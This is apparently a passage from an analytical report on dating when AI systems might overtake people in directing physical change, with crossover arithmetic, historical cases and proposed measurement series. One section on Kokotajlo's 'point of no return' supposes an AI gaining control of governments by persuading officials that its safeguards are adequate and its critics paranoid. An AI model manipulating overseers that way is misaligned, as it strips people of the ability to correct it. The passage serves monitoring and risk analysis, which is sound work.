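| Primary energy | 0.06–0.4% | 0.03–0.06% | 0.2–2% | 0–0.1% |
| Rock and soil moved | 0.004–0.05% | 0.9–2.1% | 0–3% | 0–0.5% |
| New human-made mass | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |
| Land in use | under 0.001% | under 0.2% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.1% |

Where there are real data, estimates of AI's share depend more on what is counted than on errors in the data. Driverless trucks' share of moved earth is uncertain by a factor of about two, but even its low value is 18 times the high value for AI's footprint. Driverless machines are well ahead of the footprint in moved earth but behind it in energy, because a haul truck moves a great deal of rock for each joule and a data centre moves none. Someone could therefore make AI's physical role look large by quoting tonnes hauled,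 or small by quoting land.

The ranges in the two columns for AI-chosen plans are wide for another reason. Their upper limits come from assumptions about adoption, and several of their lower limits are zero because hardly anyone records which plans an AI system chose. A few hundred randomly sampled projects, with records of who made each main choice, would narrow these ranges, whereas more accurate meters and truck counts would not. Without such a sample, the figures support only the conclusion that AI systems chose the plan for at most about 3% of the rock and soil moved in 2026, and probably for much less.

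## Dating the crossover and choosing the measures that could show it

### The arithmetic of a crossover

The date when AI systems overtake people in a yearly flow, such as the rock and soil that machines move, depends on AI's share today and on how fast each side grows. The number of years left is

ln[(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*] ÷ ln[(1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *h*)],

where *s* is AI's share, *a* is the yearly growth of the part that AI directs and *h* is the yearly growth of the rest. If AI systems direct 0.5% of a flow, people direct 199 times as much. With growth of 30% a year for the AI part and 1.5% for the rest, the gap narrows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.015 ≈ 1.28 each year, so the crossover comes after

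ln(199) ÷ ln(1.28) ≈ 21 years.

If the AI part doubles every year, the crossover is about eight years away. The table gives the number of years for other starting shares, each of which is possible for some flow today.

| AI's share today | AI part grows 10% a year | AI part grows 30% a year | AI part doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 31 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 66 | 21 | 8 |
| 3% | 43 | 14 | 5 |

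At 30% annual growth, a tenfold error in the starting share moves the crossover date by about nine years. An error in the growth rate matters more, since growth of 10% instead of 30% delays the crossover by 45 years. The tonnage hauled by Caterpillar's driverless trucks has grown by only about 10% a year since 2022, although automating haulage is different from automating the choice of where to dig.

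The formula treats AI-directed change as an addition to what people do. If AI systems instead take over work people would have done, the human part shrinks and the crossover comes slightly sooner, after about 19 years at 30% growth or seven years if the AI part doubles every year.

Stocks change more slowly. Even if AI systems directed all new building from today, human-made mass would take one doubling time, about 20 years, to cross over, or less with demolition. If builders retire 1.5% of the old stock each year and the total keeps growing as before, AI's share passes half when

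0.985^*t* = ½ × 2^(*t* ÷ 20),

which gives *t* ≈ 14 years. In practice, AI systems would take over construction gradually. If they directed half of new building by 2047, they would have directed half of the standing stock only in the 2060s.

### A handover that leaves no physical trace

These dates assume that AI's share grows as more machines are added. But companies can also hand existing mines, farms and factories over to AI, which may require only a change of software.

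Suppose 1,000 mines of equal size all use planning software. At 995 of them, people review each plan and change what they dislike, so AI systems direct 0.5% of the rock. If half of those 995 mines stop reviewing plans next year, AI's share rises to just over 50%, a crossover that the formula put 21 years away. The same trucks would still carry the same rock and burn the same diesel, so counting tonnes or joules would not reveal the change.

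The handover may happen without new software. A manager who studied every plan in January may be signing them unread by June. The log has a human approval for both months, and the manager might not be able to name the day the program began making the decisions.

Software can't take over a hand-dug well or an old tractor until somebody adds sensors and controls. This limits construction less than it seems to, because an AI system can choose a building's plan while people with ordinary tools carry it out. The share of physical change that already passes through digital plans or computer-controlled equipment would therefore show how much companies could hand over to AI quickly, but not how much they have already handed over.

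A company can also reverse a handover, at least for a while. If a mine still employs its planners, the owner can restore their review as quickly as it was removed. Restoring it would take years once the planners have left and nobody has trained replacements. A flow could therefore pass the halfway mark, fall back and pass it again, as human digging did when it passed the flow from glaciers in 1927 and dropped below it during the Depression.

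### Losing influence before output changes

Physical measures might also respond too slowly to be useful. Kokotajlo (2020) makes this argument about world GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. On this view, the important event to forecast is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both follow from new AI capabilities, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to coincide.

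AI systems could well gain influence before they speed up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, they would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies would have to design products, build factories and displace established firms. Gaining control over a government might take only one very capable system, even if it was expensive to run. Kokotajlo describes an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which would be far too expensive to replace most workers but might persuade officials that its safeguards were adequate and its critics were paranoid. Rival powers might also keep their best AI systems off the market, so that world output hardly changed while the systems became very powerful.

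Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still appeared to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and claims only that a point of no return could come before faster growth.

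One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take control, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI that can do perhaps 30% of human tasks, enough to accelerate growth, might already have the skills to take control. Events since 2020 partly support the objection. AI companies now have large revenues, and people can still regulate them or switch their systems off. But world energy supply grew by only 1.7% in 2025, so AI has come into large-scale commercial use without a visible acceleration in physical output.

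The criticism of GDP also applies to tonnes and joules, because building things takes time too. But the colonial example is mainly an argument against using totals. A map of who ruled each territory in 1700 would have shown a great change that world output barely revealed. A record of who directs physical change would be more like that map than like GDP. It could still miss an AI system that had gained influence over ministers and generals but drew up no building plans, so political and economic indicators like those Kulveit and colleagues propose would still be necessary.

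### Why physical control still matters

AI's influence would be fragile if it never extended to mines, power stations and factories, because people could cut off the electricity. The economic case for watching physical output comes from research on an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines without human labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this to follow a surge in research. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. If that continued, AI systems could become able to choose most plans well before robots could carry them out.

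*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the physical stage could go. Binder started with US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium, for instance, includes the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need. Binder then replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself. Its output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it made.

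Today's economy can't grow that way because extra factories would have no workers. It also consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Binder also models the transition, in which growth starts more slowly because there are few robots and few machine tools for making them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. The first doubling implies growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3% in 2025, so an industrial explosion would show up in ordinary electricity statistics almost at once.

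Binder considers physical output a better guide than GDP to what is at stake, because prices would collapse as machines made more machines, while military power and employment would still depend on how much got built. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Governments that no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would also have less reason to answer to them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, also links physical output to hard power, and adds that competition makes it hard for any country to hold back.

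All of this depends on AI that can do any work a person can, which Binder says does not yet exist. The calculation estimates how fast growth would be, but not when it would start or who would direct it. The owners of a fully automated economy could still decide what it made, so rapid growth would not show whether people or AI were directing it, though it would make that question more urgent.

#### How fast robots could spread

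Robot factories are a more immediate constraint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable per year by the end of 2030 | Plausible with faster expansion |
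|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The researchers distrust the doubling time for humanoids, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or publicity. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Precision gearboxes for the joints are the scarcest component, and the world now makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Output of industrial robot arms, the most established type of robot, doubles only about every eight years.

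Even if factories made ten million humanoid robots a year, one year's output would do only a small part of the world's physical work. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, together they would work 0.2 billion hours a day, compared with the 27 billion that people spend changing the world outside themselves. Matching all those hours would take 1.35 billion humanoids. If production reached ten million in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would reach that number in about 2037. Denain and Rivière leave out robots building robots, which would speed this up after the first few waves. Handing choices to AI through software could take months, while handing over physical work would take years, so a crossover in plans will probably come well before one in labour.

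### How researchers found earlier crossovers

People have already overtaken natural processes on several measures, and the record of how researchers discovered this is not encouraging. Nitrogen is the best-documented case. It makes up 78% of the air, but most living things can use it only after fixation, which splits its paired atoms and combines them with other elements. Microbes do most of this in nature. People do it by making fertiliser, growing crops such as soybeans that host these microbes, and burning fuel.

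Battye, Aneja and Schlesinger, in *Is nitrogen the next carbon?* (2017), estimate human nitrogen fixation at about 4 million tonnes in 1910, 39 million in 1960 and 190 million in 2014. The date when human fixation exceeded natural fixation depends on which estimate of natural fixation is used.

| Comparison | Natural fixation (million tonnes a year) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| All human fixation and a low estimate for land | 40 | 1960 |
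| All human fixation and a 2025 estimate for land | 65 | About 1969 |
| All human fixation and a high estimate for land | 127 | About 1980 |
| Fertiliser alone and the 2025 estimate for land | 65 | About 1985 |
| All human fixation and a central estimate for land and sea | 240 | Not by 2014 |

The 1969 date comes from assuming steady growth between 1960 and 1980. It agrees well with *Global Nitrogen Cycle* (Galloway, 2004), which dates the crossover on land to about 1970. Fertiliser alone is a closer measure of directed change, because nitrogen fixation in car engines and power stations is an unwanted by-product. The crossover date for fertiliser alone is based on production of 79 million tonnes in 1989 and growth of 5.3% a year.

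Researchers knew fairly early how much nitrogen people fixed. In *The Nitrogen Cycle*, Delwiche (1970) listed industrial fixation as one of only two quantities known with high confidence, but thought the figure for fixation in the oceans could be wrong by a factor of ten. Delwiche also worried that natural processes might not be removing fixed nitrogen as fast as people added it. *Nitrogen fixation* (Galloway, Schlesinger and colleagues, 1995) compared about 140 million tonnes of human fixation with 90 to 130 million tonnes of natural fixation on land. *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues, 1997) then stated that people fixed more nitrogen than all natural sources on land combined. A clear comparison was therefore in print about 25 years after the crossover.

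The natural total is still uncertain. *Dramatic biases in terrestrial nitrogen fixation in Earth System Models* gives published estimates for land that range from 40 to 290 million tonnes. If the highest is right, the crossover had not happened by 2014. *Global terrestrial nitrogen fixation and its modification by agriculture* (2025), the source of the 65 million figure, attributes part of the problem to where scientists took their measurements, because nitrogen-fixing organisms were 17 times more common at those sites than on average worldwide. A survey of AI direction would have the same sampling bias if it covered only companies known for their AI projects.

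The crossover between people with their livestock and wild mammals is much older. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), which describes the reconstruction by Greenspoon and colleagues, gives no crossover date, but a rough one follows from its figures. The mass of people has risen by about 700% since 1850 and that of domesticated animals by 400%. If people now account for 0.4 Gt of the combined 1.1 Gt, the total in 1850 was

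0.4 ÷ 8 + 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.19 Gt,

almost the same as the 0.2 Gt of wild mammals alive then. The crossover therefore came in about 1850. But 130 of those 200 million tonnes lived in the sea, so people and their animals must have outweighed wild land mammals well before that. People alone outweighed all wild mammals only in the twentieth century.

Comparisons with the more distant past are harder. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that large land mammals, including people and livestock, together now weigh about 4.5 times as much as wild mammals did before the extinctions that began in the last Ice Age. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that many who repeat this figure ignore how uncertain the early total is.

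The next table compares four crossovers, using the definitions that researchers most often choose.

| Crossover | Date | Figures in print by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and livestock over wild mammals | About 1850 | 2018 | 170 years |
| Digging over rivers | About 1955 | 1994 | 40 years |
| Human over natural nitrogen fixation on land | About 1970 | 1995 | 25 years |
| Human-made mass over living mass | About 2020 | 2020 | None |

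Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and earlier comparisons may exist for some of them. But the delay disappeared where researchers had yearly accounts running almost to the present. No such accounts exist for AI direction, and a delay would matter more there. If the AI part of a flow doubled every year while the rest stayed constant, AI's share would rise from 50% to 94% in the four years after the crossover.

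Setting earlier warning levels would be safer. When AI's share of a flow reaches 5%, the crossover is about four years away if the AI part doubles every year, and about 12 years away if it grows 30% a year. Statisticians could choose these levels now, before anyone has a reason to move them.

### Comparing the measures

A measure that could show the crossover needs to do well on five criteria:

- **Directed:** it counts mostly changes that somebody selected, and few by-products.
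- **Tagged:** records could show whether a person or an AI system made the choice.
- **Fast:** a real shift would appear within about a year.
- **Stable:** reasonable changes of definition would not move the result much.
- **Record:** it has a long human baseline, ideally of a century or more.

The table scores each candidate from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The scores are judgements, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

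| Measure | Directed | Tagged | Fast | Stable | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of objects in use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass of new construction each year | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All rock and soil moved | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loads moved in large mines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Freight, mass times distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Biomass movement | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass of people, livestock and wild mammals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
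| HANPP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Growth on cropland plus other harvests | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fertiliser nitrogen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Land in use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Primary energy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Useful energy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electricity in computer-controlled equipment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hours spent on physical change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing capacity | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
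| AI footprint | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimization power in bits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GDP | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A zero for "directed" or "tagged" should rule a measure out, however high its other scores, because a long record can't make up for leaving out who chose the changes. This eliminates HANPP, primary energy and GDP, despite their long records, as well as the AI footprint, which does not record what AI systems chose.

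Among the remaining measures, flows do better than stocks. The mass of objects in use has excellent historical data, but even if all construction were handed over to AI, the resulting objects would take years to make up most of that mass. New construction can be measured from the same historical data and responds much sooner. It still scores only 1 for speed because builders often follow designs that are a year or more old. It also scores 1 for stability because the known crossover date for human-made mass shifts by decades if one includes excavated earth or counts the water in living things.

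Large mines score better than world totals of moved earth because their machines can weigh each load and log its destination, but they leave out most earthworks. Fertiliser scores surprisingly well because a tonne of nitrogen is the same measure everywhere, farmers spread it deliberately, and the data series goes back more than a century. But many farmers spread it by hand and keep no records.

Kokotajlo suggests that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better proxy than GDP for how close a point of no return is. Market value responds within minutes and might work well as an early warning. But it reflects what investors expect AI to earn, and it doesn't show who chose a particular mine plan.

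### A small set of series

The best candidates combine into four yearly series, which together cover building, digging, farming and energy use.

| Series | What to record for each item | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| New construction | Mass, who chose the plan, who approved it | A random sample of projects, with design files and interviews |
| Loads in large mines | Weight, destination, who assigned the load, who drew up the digging plan | Truck and dispatch logs |
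| Crops and fertiliser | Area, harvest, nitrogen spread, who chose the crop and the amount | Farm surveys matched to satellite maps |
| Electricity in computer-controlled equipment | Kilowatt-hours, whether a person or a program changed the setting, who set the target | Meter readings matched to control logs |

The attribution rule for statisticians should apply to all four series, including its approval tests, its separate shares for goals and plans, and its "unknown" category. Two more figures would help to interpret each series. The share of the activity that already runs on digital plans or computer-controlled equipment shows how much a change of software could hand over to AI systems. The loss from removing either the humans or the AI systems shows how hard the handover would be to reverse. A sector passes parity when losing its AI systems would reduce output more than losing its people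 would, which may happen before or after AI systems choose most of its plans.

The human baseline is easier to build than it looks, because AI systems chose hardly any building plans, mine layouts or crops before the late 2010s. Statisticians can therefore label nearly all earlier change as human-directed without examining old decisions. This would give new construction a baseline from 1900 and fertiliser one from about 1910. Attribution becomes difficult only for recent years, and researchers can still interview many of the people who made those choices.

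A modest survey could date a crossover but could not predict it long in advance. A random sample of 400 construction projects measures a share near 50% to within about five percentage points. If the AI-directed part grows by 30% a year, AI's share rises by about six points a year as it passes half, so a yearly survey could date the crossover to within a year. At a share of 0.5%, the same sample would contain about two AI-directed projects on average, but could easily contain none or five by chance. Measuring such a small share to within a fifth of its value would take about 20,000 projects. Early surveys should therefore concentrate on the kinds of project where AI systems already make the most choices, and weight the results to represent all projects.

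### Misreadings to expect

Better records can make it look as if AI has taken over choices from humans when it hasn't. If the unknown part of a series falls from 30% to 10%, and half of the newly classified choices turn out to be AI-directed, AI's measured share rises by ten percentage points even if nothing has changed at the sites. Each release should therefore give AI's share under two assumptions: that humans directed every unknown choice, and that AI did.

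AI's share can also rise because people are doing less. In a housing slump, small builders might stop work while work on software-planned warehouses continued. AI's share of construction would then rise even though AI systems had directed no more tonnes than the year before. Each series therefore needs absolute amounts, in tonnes, kilowatt-hours or hectares, alongside percentages.

An AI system that does the same job with less rock or electricity lowers its own share of physical change. A fall in AI-directed tonnes could therefore come from better planning or from people taking decisions back. Counting the mines and buildings where AI systems make the main choices would show which it was.

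Suppliers will be tempted to relabel older products as AI. If a company does this with its rule-based dispatch system, a survey that relies on product names will show a sudden jump in AI use. Surveyors should ask what the system decides and by what standard, and keep that test fixed for years at a time. If they change it, they should recalculate the earlier figures.

A crossover in plans might mean only that clients gave short instructions and liked what they received, while people still set every goal and could stop every project. Newspapers will probably report it as the day AI took over. A crossover in goals would be far more serious, and only separate figures for plans and goals could show which had happened. A single year with AI's share above half is also weak evidence. Requiring the share to stay above half for three years running would prevent false announcements but delay a true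 one by two years, so each release should report the first crossing as provisional.

The most dangerous mistake would be to take low figures as proof that people are safe. All four series could stay close to zero even if AI systems gained decisive influence over several governments while human architects still designed every school.
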